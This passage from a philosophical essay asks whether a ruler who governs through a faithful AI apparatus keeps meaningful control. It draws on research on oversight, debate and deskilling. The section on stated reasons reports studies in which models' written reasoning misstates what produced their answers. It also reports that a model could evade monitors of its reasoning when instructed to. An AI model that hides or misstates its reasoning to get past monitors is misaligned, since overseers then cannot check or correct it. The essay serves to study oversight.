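Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a system no human understands and endorses is not under meaningful human control, "no matter how intelligent and reason-responsive" it may be. They compare it to a brainwashed person, whose behaviour responds to someone else's reasons and not to his own. The apparatus in the bread example seems to be such a system. It responds to the ruler's reasons, but its behaviour does not trace back to his understanding, and perhaps not to anyone's.

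The apparatus acts on the ruler's own reasons, so the comparison with brainwashing doesn't fit him well. He is more like a man whose secretary writes his letters in a language he cannot read, and who always gets the replies he hoped for. Nobody has added other aims to the letters, but he doesn't know what he has promised in them.

The drunk driver also shows why tracing is a better guide to responsibility than to control. His earlier choice makes him responsible for the crash, but it doesn't put him in control of the car. A ruler who switched on an apparatus he did not understand might likewise be responsible for the empty seed store, although he never decided to empty it.

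The tracing condition also requires less understanding than it may seem to, since no one has to follow the forty pages on the mills. A ruler might know enough about the apparatus's abilities and effects if he had learned that it is reliable about prices, unreliable about villages, and sometimes closes businesses for reasons he cannot check. The ruler in the example doesn't know these things, but someone could teach him. The moral half of the condition, like Article 36's demand for accountability, has little to do with power, since an autocrat who believes that no subject may judge him would fail it however much power he had.

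### The engineer who understands

The tracing condition requires only one human who understands the apparatus, and that human may be a designer, a programmer or an operator. It matters which one when we ask who rules. If the ruler's chief engineer understands the apparatus and accepts responsibility for what it does, the apparatus meets both conditions, but the ruler may not be the one who controls it.

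Her power comes from configuring the apparatus. Understanding it would not be enough, just as understanding eclipses does not let an astronomer control them. A faithful system acts on the ruler's wishes, but she decided how it infers them. She chose how much weight to give his speeches and his private remarks, and how sure the apparatus must be before it acts without asking him. At 90% it might send him five questions a day, and at 99% it might send him five hundred, more than he could answer. Her setting therefore affects which decisions he makes himself.

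The tracking test can show how much depends on her. If she had defined hoarding as holding more than a year's supply, the village in the north would still have its seed. The village's loss therefore depended on her choice as well as on the ruler's order. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that the reasons a system tracks may belong to designers, programmers or legislators rather than to the person using it.

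The ruler can dismiss the person who chooses the settings, as Mill's Czar could send any official to Siberia. But her successor would also have to choose settings, and the ruler could not tell whether the new ones were better. He has replaced thousands of officials with machines and still depends on at least one person. If he fears a palace coup, he might prefer that nobody understood the system, since nobody could then use that understanding against him.

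The two kinds of understanding may also belong to different people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility for its use to the commanders, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. They conclude that nobody satisfies the tracing condition. The same would be true if the engineer knew the data on villages was poor but thought the bread order was the ruler's business, while the ruler took responsibility for the order but thought the data was excellent.

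### What he wants and what he has reason to want

It is unclear what counts as a reason that the apparatus should track. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes *normative* reasons, which favour an action, from *motivating* reasons, for which someone acts. In Veluwenkamp's (2022) example, Alida's motivating reason for taking an umbrella to work is that she believes it will rain and doesn't want to get wet. If it is not going to rain, she has no normative reason to take it.

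Veluwenkamp argues that meaningful human control requires a system to track normative reasons. The framework is appealing because it draws on theories of when people are responsible for what they do, such as the theory of guidance control, and those theories deny that a drug addict is in control. The addict acts on her motives, since she wants a high and believes that the drug will give her one, but she cannot respond to the good reason she has to stop. If control required only that behaviour follow motives, she would have it. The theories must therefore be about normative reasons, and so must any account of meaningful human control that relies on them.

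An apparatus that tracks normative reasons would not always carry out a despot's orders. Suppose he orders the arrest of a merchant because he wrongly believes that the man is hoarding grain. The apparatus would leave the merchant alone, and the ruler might be glad of this once he knew the facts. Suppose he then orders it to let a rebellious province starve, and his only mistake is about what is right. According to Veluwenkamp, most philosophers hold that normative reasons are facts. On that view, the fact that people will starve counts against the order whether or not he cares, and an apparatus that responded to this reason would not carry out the order.

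Some philosophers think instead that a person's normative reasons always depend on his motivations. As Veluwenkamp explains, some of them add that everyone would have the same motivations under ideal conditions. On their view, the apparatus should track what the ruler would want under those conditions, not what he wants now. Others accept that a thoroughly bad man has no reason to be good. Only this last position lets a cruel ruler's actual wishes determine what the apparatus should track, provided he has his facts right.

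Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven seem to disagree with Veluwenkamp about bad aims. They imagine a commander who carries out an unlawful attack with a weapon she knows cannot comply with the laws of war. They argue that the weapon tracks her reasons, although those reasons are wrong, and that she is clearly to blame. One could defend their view by treating the commander and the weapon as a single mechanism. Unlike the addict, she could have responded to the reasons against the attack, and then she would not have used the weapon. A cruel ruler might keep control in the same way, as long as he could respond to the province's hunger and the apparatus would then feed the province.

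The normative reading may be right about responsibility, but it is a poor way to judge a ruler's power. A king whose army refused every unjust order would have less power, even though his state would be better.

Veluwenkamp raises a second problem. The fact that people will starve seems to be a reason for anyone to feed them, and classical utilitarians think all moral reasons are like this. If the apparatus responds to a reason that belongs equally to the ruler, the engineer and everyone else, its response doesn't show which of them is in control. The solution Veluwenkamp finds most plausible is to use tracing alone to determine who is in control and responsible. The ruler would then not control the apparatus, even if it followed his wishes exactly, because he does not understand it.

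### Four kinds of apparatus

The table sorts cases by what the apparatus responds to and by whether anyone understands it. The engineer in the middle column also accepts that she must answer for what the apparatus does.

| What the apparatus responds to | An engineer understands it | Nobody understands it |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler's motives, good or bad | Under meaningful human control on the 2018 account, with his reasons and her understanding | Does what he wants, but is under nobody's meaningful control |
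| Moral reasons, whatever he wants | Under meaningful human control, which may be hers | Does what is right, but is under nobody's meaningful control |

Suppose the ruler orders the apparatus to starve the province. If it responds to his motives, it stops the grain trains. If the engineer understands it, she knows what the order will do and may be able to change the settings before the trains stop. On Veluwenkamp's normative reading, the apparatus would not be under meaningful human control even though she understands it, because it does not respond to the reasons against the order. If nobody understands it, the province still starves, and only the ruler is in a position to prevent it.

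An apparatus that responds to moral reasons keeps feeding the province. It is faithful in the sense assumed so far only if the ruler happens to want what is right, and he becomes a nominal ruler the first time he wants something wrong. If the engineer understands this apparatus, she may control it, although she can hardly be said to rule if it would also refuse her unjust orders. If nobody understands it, the province depends on the goodness of a machine that no human can explain.

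The right-hand column shows a problem with using the framework to measure the ruler's power. It includes both an apparatus that carries out his cruellest order and one that ignores it. He is far more powerful with the first, but both get the same verdict because neither traces back to a human who understands it. This is a real defect, but mainly in how humans as a whole relate to the machine.

### Near and distant reasons

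Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, offer a more precise way to describe which of the ruler's reasons the apparatus follows. They arrange reasons by their distance from what a system does, from *proximal* (near) to *distal* (far). When a car turns right, the driver's most proximal reason is her intention to steer right. Her more distal reasons are her plan to go home, her wish to be in bed early, and her aim of doing well at work. Distal reasons are usually more complex and take effect through proximal ones.

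A system can respond to one kind of reason but not the other. In 2016 a man died when his Tesla, driving on autopilot, failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road. The car responded well to his proximal reasons. It drove itself because he had let go of the wheel, and it would have braked if he had pressed the pedal. But he also intended to arrive safely. The car also failed to detect that he was unready to take over, so it did nothing to serve that intention, such as slowing down and pulling over.

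The ruler has almost no proximal reasons about grain, since he has no view on which cargo to buy or which mill to lend to. The apparatus can follow only his distal reasons, which are to keep bread cheap, the capital quiet and the throne safe. This need not mean he lacks control. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio point out that someone who takes a train plans to arrive at a certain time without intending any particular speed or route.

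They do warn that an older engineering notion of control could count people as in control when they hold "very loose reins" and their general plans pass through processes they don't understand. What the system does may then drift away from what the people decided. A faithful apparatus reduces that danger, but it cannot remove conflicts between the ruler's own reasons. Just as the Tesla driver wanted both to let go of the wheel and to stay alive, the ruler wants both to leave the details to the apparatus and to avoid starving the north. His two wishes seem compatible until someone opens the seed store, which happens in his absence.

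Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also accept that several agents can control a system at once, and that a whole company or state can control one. The ruler might control the ends while the engineer controls much of the means. That describes most governments fairly well, but it doesn't settle who prevails when the ruler and the engineer want different things.

### Setting the agenda and inspecting afterwards

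If control can lie in distal reasons, the ruler may not need to follow individual steps. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) develop this idea for AI agents that act on their own for long periods. They imagine a professor whose AI secretary handles dozens of messages an hour. Approving each message would defeat the purpose of having a secretary, and checking only the overall results would be too coarse. They propose that she also exercise control beforehand, by writing a *normative agenda*, and afterwards, by inspecting what the secretary did and revising the agenda.

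An agenda has four kinds of content, and the ruler could write all of them for the bread order:

- **Purposes:** keep bread below 10 coins, but let it rise to 11 before any province goes short.
- **Boundaries:** take no seed grain, and arrest nobody without his signature.
- **Considerations:** he does not want the north to hate him.
- **Triggers for asking him:** any plan that would close a business with more than a hundred workers.

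The ruler doesn't have to think of everything in advance. In the professor's case, each meeting the secretary declines looks reasonable, but over a week most of the people turned away are students who want supervision. The professor never wrote down that students matter to her. She notices the omission only when she sees the pattern, and then revises the agenda.

Inspecting patterns could help the ruler too. Suppose the apparatus seizes 90 grain stores during the winter, and 70 of them are in the north, which has a tenth of the country's villages. If the seizures were spread evenly across villages, nine would be in the north. The ruler can see that this difference needs explaining even if he doesn't understand any of the seizures. If he had instead read 200 random steps a day, he would have covered 18,000 of the winter's 3.6 million steps and, on average, found fewer than one of the 90 seizures.

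Baum and colleagues also answer Veluwenkamp's question about whose reasons a system tracks. The reasons in the agenda belong to the professor because of her roles, such as supervisor, which requires her to give her students time. Similarly, feeding the north could count as the ruler's reason because he is the ruler, even if he doesn't care about it. But a university largely defines what a professor owes her students, while an autocrat can decide for himself what a ruler owes the north, so the reasons that come with his role may be only what he wants.

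The method produces documents that can be mistaken for control. Baum and colleagues call this risk the *illusion of control* and warn that agendas and inspections can become "oversight theatre" that satisfies regulators but changes nothing. They think three features of their approach make the illusion easier to detect, though none prevents it: the agenda must give reasons as well as rules, inspection must cover patterns over time, and the professor must answer for harm even if she followed every procedure.

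An autocrat lacks most of this protection. The professor's neglected students can demand an explanation, and in doing so tell her something she had missed. The village in the north could have told the ruler about its seed, but nobody there has the standing to question him. He also has no regulator to deceive, so he is the person most likely to be misled by his annual agenda and inspections.

It is also doubtful that the ruler can do the inspecting. Baum and colleagues require that the person in charge be able to do it, and they reject any system that produces a million justifications "no human can read", even if every one is correct. They add that a person without support will fail at the task even if the technology is sound. They take the evidence on current AI agents to suggest that such systems do not yet meet their requirements, and they would postpone the use of high-risk systems that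 cannot meet them.

Summaries by province can show the ruler only what the apparatus does, and only if someone counts the right things. Suppose his agenda works as he wrote it. The apparatus plans to close the two largest mills, finds that they employ more than a hundred people, and stops to ask him. He asks for its reasons, and it sends him the forty pages.

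## Whether he can judge work he cannot follow

The ruler can order the two mills reopened, but he has no idea whether he should. This is a problem both for the view that he rules because bread stays cheap and for the view that he rules because he could step in. He can aim at an outcome only if he can tell when he has missed it, and being able to step in gives him little control if he does so at random.

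### Bread, plots and topsoil

How well he can judge depends on what he ordered. Anyone can check the price of bread by walking into a bakery, but it is much harder to check whether an arrest did any good. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, coined the term *credence qualities* for qualities that a buyer cannot evaluate in normal use, even after buying. Their example is the removal of an appendix, which was worth doing only if the organ was diseased. The patient cannot tell from how he feels afterwards whether it was, and would have to pay extra to find out.

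Suppose the ruler orders the apparatus to protect him from coups. At the end of the year it reports that it has prevented twelve plots and arrested 300 people. There has been no coup, but in most years there would have been none anyway.

He learns more about his bread order from two winters than he learns about the arrests from ten years without a coup. With the figures used earlier, bread stays cheap with probability 0.95 if he gives the order and 0.30 if he doesn't. One winter of cheap bread is about three times as likely if his order works as if it does nothing, and two in a row are about ten times as likely. If a year passes without a coup with probability 0.99 when the arrests work and 0.95 when they do nothing, one quiet year is only 1.04 times as likely if they work, and ten in a row are about 1.5 times as likely. If he began with even odds, after those ten years he should think there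 is a 60% chance that the arrests work.

The ruler could get better evidence by choosing one of the twelve plots, reading its file and sending someone to question the prisoners. But that person would have to tell a conspiracy from three officers complaining over dinner, and frightened prisoners may confess to a plot that never existed.

Other results become visible only after many years. Suppose the apparatus keeps bread cheap by having farmers in the west sow wheat on the same fields every year. The soil thins, and in the twelfth year the harvest fails. The ruler has had eleven years of excellent reports, and so much else has changed by then that he may blame the weather. One order can have results of every sort. Here the ruler sees the price of bread at once and the damage to the soil years later, and he may never learn whether the arrested merchants were really hoarding.

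Darby and Karni were concerned with fraud, which a faithful apparatus would not commit. It would never invent a plot, but it could be wrong about one, and later events would not reveal the mistake to the ruler or to the apparatus. It may also be less skilled at judgments that cannot be checked. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that AI systems already rival the best humans in fields where a program can check the answer, but lag in fuzzier ones, such as designing scientific experiments. If that pattern lasts, the apparatus will be least reliable where the ruler is least able to detect its mistakes.

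Even if the apparatus serves the ruler well, it may matter whether he can check that it does. In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, the philosopher Emanuele Ratti (2026) adapts the tracking condition to scientists who use machine learning. He holds that a method tracks their standards only if someone can establish that it does. By that test, the apparatus could prevent exactly the plots the ruler wants prevented and still be outside his control, if no one could establish that it did. This seems too strict if control means getting what one wants, but it is about right if control means being able to correct what goes wrong. The second meaning fits one of Ratti's reasons for valuing control, which is that it makes people more likely to spot a problem.

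### What an explanation has to do

If the ruler orders a faithful apparatus to explain truthfully why it closed the mills, it will try. But its explanation could be false even though it is trying to tell the truth, or true but too difficult for him to understand. It could also be true and clear but leave out something he would have asked about if he had known to.

The forty pages may be entirely true, but he cannot follow them. He can follow "The big mills waste flour", which is also true, but it is only a small part of the argument, and the rest might have changed his mind. Even if the apparatus found a way to explain the whole argument about flour clearly, he might still not learn that one mill was the only employer in its district, because he asked about flour.

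The apparatus would have reported this to him if it had registered that he cared about the district, but it may have been wrong about his concerns here, as it was with the seed store.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

People often misreport their own motives in good faith, and an AI system might do the same. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, in what researchers call a *chain of thought*. Researchers have tested whether these written steps are what actually produces the answer. (They call this property "faithfulness", which has nothing to do with loyalty to a ruler.)

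Some researchers add a hint to a question, such as a sign that the user favours one answer, and check whether a model that changes its answer admits to using the hint. Others tamper with the model's reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment on Anthropic's Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, added mistakes to it or reworded it. If the answer stays the same when the reasoning is spoiled, the reasoning probably did not produce it.

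*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found the problem even in ordinary questions without planted hints. Models trained to think at length did better, but their stated reasoning was still not entirely accurate. Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* reached the conclusion stated in its title. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines a related gap between the reasoning that models write for themselves and the answers they then give.

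Accurate reasoning can also be incomplete. *Lie to Me* reports that researchers have found a model's reasoning can appear faithful but be hard to monitor because it omits key factors.

The written reasoning of newer systems may be less useful still. OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra reported that models of this class could evade the monitors that read their reasoning. The evidence came largely from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to evade them, and OpenAI found no sign that the model was hiding its reasoning in innocent-looking text. The model card, as quoted by The Stack, describes a "substantial decrease" in how well Astra's reasoning can be monitored. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies extending its new design until humans could not follow models' reasoning steps at all.

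The ruler's AI systems are ordered to be open with him, so he learns little from tests of a model ordered to hide things. The trend in AI design away from reasoning in words matters more to him. A system that did not reason in words would have to compose its reasons afterwards, and even if it did so honestly, he would have no record to check them against.

He might not need the real reasons to judge the decision, though. If the forty pages contain a good argument for closing the mills, then closing them is a good idea even if the apparatus had a different reason, just as a proof is valid however the mathematician found it. But he needs the real reasons to predict what the apparatus will do next. If it is really closing any mill whose owner sells to the provinces, he won't be able to predict the next closure from an argument about flour, even a good one.

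### Two advisers who disagree

The apparatus may not identify what the ruler would have asked, but an opponent trying to win an argument has a reason to look for it. In a proposal called *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge chooses between them. The hope is that lies and weak arguments are easier to expose than to defend. The ruler could order a copy of his apparatus to argue against closing the mills. The copy would mention the district if it predicted that he might care about it.

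Several experiments compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer and the judge may question it. The experimenters assign the adviser's answer, which is wrong half the time.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked people hard questions about science-fiction stories they had not read. The AI debaters had read the stories and could quote passages, which a tool checked against the text. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half sceptical, to judge factual claims about the disease. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose ten scientific and technological developments that most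 people know little about, such as mirror life. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate with three short turns a side, and chose again. The five experiments produced 507 human judgments.

The table shows how often the human judges chose the right answer. Khan and colleagues measured unaided judgment separately, and the other two teams asked the same people before and after they received help.

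| Experiment | What the judges lacked | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | The text of the story | 60% unaided, 78% aided | 60% unaided, 88% aided |
| Rahman and colleagues | Expert knowledge of COVID-19 | 61.4% before, 60.0% after | 63.2% before, 70.1% after |
| Carro and colleagues | Knowledge of an unfamiliar technology | 51.3% before, 48.8% after | 41.3% before, 57.6% after |

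Debate helped in every case, and a single adviser helped only in the first. In 140 of Rahman and colleagues' sessions, the judge began with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, and only 49.3% of those judges were still right at the end. A faithful apparatus would not argue for what it believed to be false, so it could mislead the ruler in this way only when it was itself mistaken.

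The large gain in the first experiment suggests that debate could help a ruler who does not know what his apparatus does. The judges had not read the story but could have understood it, and debate brought their scores close to the 89% that people with the text had achieved in earlier work. The ruler would likewise understand at once that a village had lost its seed if he were told. If two systems argued over yesterday's 40,000 steps and quoted from records he could trust, he might discover the loss far more reliably than by reading a random sample.

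The mills are a harder case because he cannot follow the argument. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) points out that most of the encouraging results for debate come from experiments that deny the judge the reference material, and that nobody has established whether humans will understand the debates. The third experiment is a better guide because it hid no text from its judges. After a debate, they answered 57.6% of two-choice questions correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. That is a real improvement, since the experimenters had arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. But a ruler with the same accuracy would misjudge roughly four plans in ten, which is too many for his judgment to be reliable.

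He would also want to apply what he learned from one debate to the next. Carro and colleagues asked some participants about a different aspect of the same topic after the debate, and their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The researchers' statistical test gives no evidence that the rise was more than chance (p = 1.0), though they describe it as a benefit that carries over.

Groups did better than individuals, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3% when several judges cast weighted votes. A ruler could use a council this way, but its members would then do much of the judging.

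He might prefer to delegate the judging to a simpler AI system that he trusted, but the results of doing so are mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall may be due to chance. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of stronger and weaker models on programming problems and logic puzzles. One system proposed a solution, another criticised it, and the weaker model judged. Criticism helped in three pairs, where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the judge relied on the critic's claims and checked less than before.

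The same could happen at court. Suppose the critic claims that the remaining mills cannot supply the eastern districts once the river freezes. A ruler who checks claims looks up where the mills are and when the river froze last year. If he instead treats the claim as testimony, he learns only that his advisers disagree, and he probably sides with the one he already trusts.

### When overruling makes things worse

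In these experiments the adviser often argued for an answer it had been told to defend, whereas the ruler's adviser gives its own opinion, and he knows that it is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested a situation closer to the ruler's. They gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The participants guessed, questioned an AI model that they knew to be right most of the time, and guessed again. The experimenters had chosen the questions so that the model's own answer was right on exactly three of every four.

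The participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model. The model was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better by copying its answers.

Recchia and colleagues gave each of 192 participants one question that the model had answered wrongly. In 72 cases, or 38%, the participant rejected the model's answer and got the question right. Given their overall score, participants must also have rejected about 18% of the model's right answers. They could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but not well enough.

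How well is well enough? Let a be the probability that the adviser is right about a choice between two plans, w the probability that the ruler rejects a wrong recommendation, and r the probability that he rejects a right one. Overruling improves his results only if the mistakes he corrects outnumber the ones he makes:

(1 − a)w > ar, or equivalently w/r > a/(1 − a)

When the adviser is right 75% of the time, the ruler's interventions do more good than harm only if he is more than 3 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. The participants were about twice as likely. The ratio must exceed 19 when the adviser is right 95% of the time, and 99 when it is right 99% of the time. As the adviser improves, the ruler must therefore get better at telling wrong answers from right ones, but its plans are also likely to become harder to judge. Elasky and colleagues cite a study of four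 oversight games in which the overseer's success rate fell as the system it oversaw grew stronger.

The two defences of the ruler's power therefore conflict. If power means getting the outcomes he wants, he should sign everything, because his own judgment can only make those outcomes worse. If power means being able to step in, he still has it, but he would be foolish to use it.

But the formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, and the ruler doesn't have to. He could sign nearly everything and save his objections for plans that might cause a famine, where correcting one mistake is worth delaying twenty good plans. Showing him arguments for and against a plan might help him catch those mistakes. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, showing people arguments for both answers made them more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong, though not overall.

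He may also have knowledge that the apparatus lacks. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed earlier, more hopeful research and concluded that people had probably done well partly because they had knowledge the models lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. The ruler's advantage in grain and flour will soon be gone, if he ever had one. He might keep an advantage for longer on the question of what he is unwilling to do. He does not need to understand agriculture to know that he would not take a village's seed, and his objection is not a guess about a fact on which the apparatus has better information.

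Doing his own research may help him less than he expects. In a second study, Recchia and colleagues let participants check a model's long answers by searching online. Participants became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

### What the grandmasters learned

Perhaps the apparatus could teach him. The best evidence that people can learn from a machine what no human knows comes from chess. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched its internal workings for patterns that distinguished the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept the patterns that were missing from human games and that another AI system could learn from examples.

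They then worked with four grandmasters. Each tried puzzles that called for these ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. Their scores rose from 0 to 42%, from 33 to 58%, from 25 to 42%, and from 38 to 44%. Each score is based on only 12 or 16 puzzles, so the fourth grandmaster solved just one more puzzle than before. The later puzzles may also have been easier, and the experiment had no group that practised without seeing the solutions.

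Still, all four improved, and their comments suggest they were learning something. One called one of AlphaZero's pawn advances "not natural" because it exposed the king, but came to see the point of it. Others did not always trust what they had learned. In the final round they often mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose a different one.

So people can learn some of what a machine discovers. How much is unclear, because the researchers selected teachable ideas. The pupils were also among the best chess players alive and were studying the subject they knew best, whereas a ruler may have to judge how a mill is run without ever having been inside one.

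The teaching method would suit him better than the forty pages. The grandmasters learned from examples, without a theory, and new puzzles showed how much they had understood. The apparatus could show the ruler a dozen past decisions about mills and their results, then describe a dozen new cases and ask him what it would do. If he could predict its choices, he would understand it at least that well, and if he couldn't, he would know not to trust his sense of having understood. But the apparatus's choices would count as the right answers, so he would learn to agree with it, and to judge it he would also have to learn when it is wrong.

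### What people lose by relying on a machine

The ruler may lose whatever judgment he starts with, and so may the clerks who are supposed to take over if he switches the apparatus off. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland. In late 2021 their four clinics introduced an AI tool that points out growths in the bowel that may become cancerous, and used it in some examinations but not in others. In examinations done without the tool, the doctors found such a growth in 28.4% of 795 during the three months before it arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 during the three months after.

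These doctors had been practising for 28 years on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If three months of working with AI made them worse at spotting abnormalities, a ruler has reason to worry that his clerks could lose their skills too. Rogelberg (2025) reported that Marcin Romańczyk, who led the study, was surprised by the result and speculated that relying too much on AI was part of the cause.

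The study does not show that it was. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without the tool, and Zhou notes that the patients differed between the two periods and that the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking. The average number of growths found per examination did not fall significantly. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on another colonoscopy study, takes the opposite view and calls that study's result a reassuring signal.

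Doctors seem to do better while the tool is on. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found growths in 44.7% of examinations with such tools and 36.7% without. A patient might reasonably accept some loss of unaided skill for that. A ruler's position is worse in one respect, because the clinics could count the growths their doctors found and notice the decline, but nobody counts the objections a ruler no longer thinks of. He also has little reason to practise, since in Aghion and Tirole's model learning is worth less as the apparatus improves.

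### An experiment that might settle it

None of these experiments measures whether the ruler would reject the plans he would have rejected if he had understood them, which is what matters most for him. Most of them used factual questions with known answers, but whether to close the mills depends partly on what he cares about. A better experiment is possible, though expensive.

An experiment could build on *sandwiching*, in which researchers test whether non-experts with help from AI can come close to the judgment of experts. Several hundred people would each govern a simulated city through a capable AI system that tried to do what they wanted. They would first write down their priorities, and the system would then propose plans that a beginner could not evaluate but could learn to evaluate in a month. One group would sign every plan, another would ask the system to explain itself, and a third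 would hear two systems argue.

Afterwards, human teachers would spend the month teaching everyone the subject. The participants would then look again at the plans they had approved or rejected and decide which decisions they regretted. If the people who heard debates had fewer regrets than those who signed everything, and kept that advantage as the plans became harder, then a person could judge work he cannot follow, at least well enough to make his interventions useful. If the advantage disappeared as the plans became harder, a ruler who understood far less than his AI systems would gain nothing from his power to intervene.

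The result would be hard to extend to plans that nobody could learn to evaluate in a lifetime, since no one could find out whether they regretted approving them. Another difficulty is that a month of lessons on how a city feeds itself could change what a person wants as well as what he knows, so his second verdict might reflect priorities he did not have when he signed.

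## Whether the ruler's will is still his own

A month of lessons on how a city feeds itself might change what a person wants for the city. The ruler gets such lessons throughout his reign, nearly all of them from the apparatus. It supplies the one-page summary, the plans he can choose between and the forecast of what each would do. He decides from this material, and the apparatus carries out his decision. The best argument that he has power over the price of bread was that the price would change if his wishes did. That argument is much weaker if his wishes would change whenever the apparatus wrote a different summary.

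### Power over what people want

Dahl looked for power in changes to what people do. Two of his critics, Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, argued that people also exercise power by keeping awkward questions from coming up. In *Power: A Radical View*, the political theorist Steven Lukes added a *third dimension*, power over what others believe and desire. *Social theory and the problem of power pt 4* (Social Theory Applied, 2013) quotes his suggestion that the greatest power is to make people want what you want them to want, because they then comply without a struggle.

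Lukes was thinking of people whose superiors shape their desires, as autocrats have long done to their subjects with schoolbooks and parades. Applying the idea to the ruler reverses it, since the influence would come from below, and it fits him imperfectly. *Social theory and the problem of power part 5* (Social Theory Applied, 2013) describes power on Lukes's account as one person intentionally affecting another against that person's interests, and a faithful apparatus has no such intention. Lukes has also allowed that people can shape one another's desires without meaning to, but he still has in mind influence that harms the person influenced, and it isn't obvious that the apparatus harms the ruler.

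The ruler's desires can still come from the apparatus. Two summaries of the same winter could both be true and 400 words long, but one might open with the price of bread and the number of loaves sold, and the other with the 90 grain stores that the apparatus seized, most of them in the north. The first may make him want to extend the price limit to the provinces, and the second may make him want to stop the seizures. No summary of 3.6 million steps is neutral, so the apparatus influences what he wants whatever its motives are.

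Lukes's critics object that he defines people's real interests by desires they don't have but would have in other circumstances. To show that power has distorted someone's desires, an observer must say what that person would have wanted without it. Anyone who claims that the ruler's will is no longer his own must likewise say what he would have wanted without the AI systems. If he had no information, he would have no opinion about the mills, and if he relied on his father's clerks, their reports would have shaped his opinion. Complete information would make him a different person from any he has been.

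### The corridor to the ruler's ear

In 1954 the German jurist Carl Schmitt wrote a dialogue about rulers and the people who inform them, available in English in *Dialogues on Power and Space* and in Russian in *Разговор о власти и о доступе к властителю* (2007). Schmitt had sided with the Nazis after 1933 and defended Hitler's killing of political opponents, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt*. His argument is good, though Grimaldi (2019), in *The Solitude of Power*, connects the dialogue to Schmitt's interrogation at Nuremberg and reads it as partly a defence by a man who wanted to appear as an intellectual without access to power.

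Schmitt begins from the ruler's limits, writing that "even the most absolute Prince must trust reports and information" (Grimaldi's translation). He compares the reports to an endless sea of truth and lies from which the cleverest monarch can scoop a few drops. Whoever brings the ruler information therefore has a share of his power, whether as a minister or as someone who merely has his ear. An antechamber of such people forms around every ruler, with a corridor leading to him. As his power grows, the corridor matters more, because he loses touch with everyone outside it.

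Schmitt's most useful example is Fredersdorf, the valet of Frederick the Great. As Schmitt tells it, the king became so distrustful that he spoke frankly only to Fredersdorf, who became influential while remaining loyal and devoted. His loyalty may even have increased his influence. The apparatus is in a similar position, but it also runs the grain supply.

Some rulers have tried to get around the corridor. The caliph Harun al-Rashid went out at night in disguise to hear the truth in the taverns of Baghdad. Schmitt wonders what he learned there, and thinks that rulers who look for other informants come to depend on them instead.

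Bismarck tried to control ministers' access to Wilhelm II, and lost. In his resignation letter of 1890, he claimed the right to receive any guest he liked, but denied that the Kaiser could hear a minister's report unless Bismarck was present. A ruler's AI systems have roughly the control Bismarck wanted, since hardly any report reaches the ruler without passing through them.

But Schmitt is too quick to conclude that whoever informs a ruler shares his power. A forecaster who warns a farmer of frost affects when he sows, but she does not control the farm. She would have power over it if she could choose her forecast to get the sowing date she wanted. A faithful apparatus has no such aim of its own. The ruler's decisions may depend heavily on how it words a page and still serve only his purposes. He can lose control this way without anyone else gaining it, as he can by depending on the apparatus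 for bread.

### His order, his wish and his informed wish

A faithful system does what the ruler wants, but that could mean what he ordered, what he wants now, or what he would want if he were fully informed. The three may coincide in an easy winter, but they may differ when the harvest is late and poor.

| The apparatus is faithful to | What it does | Price of a loaf |
|---|---|---|
| His order | Takes seed grain, because he ordered a price below 10 coins | 9.9 coins |
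| His present wish | Leaves the seed alone, because he doesn't want the north to go hungry | 11 coins |
| His informed wish | Lets the price rise, gives poor families money for bread, and rests the fields in the west | 14 coins |

In the last row, the ruler believes that cheap bread keeps the capital quiet. The apparatus predicts that if he understood soil, the history of bread riots and what makes farmers sow, he would prefer to pay poor families and stop holding down the price of bread. He would be furious if he read about this plan today.

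An AI system that is faithful to the ruler's order needs only his words, so it has the least reason to deal with his mind. It is also the kind of system that leaves the seed store empty.

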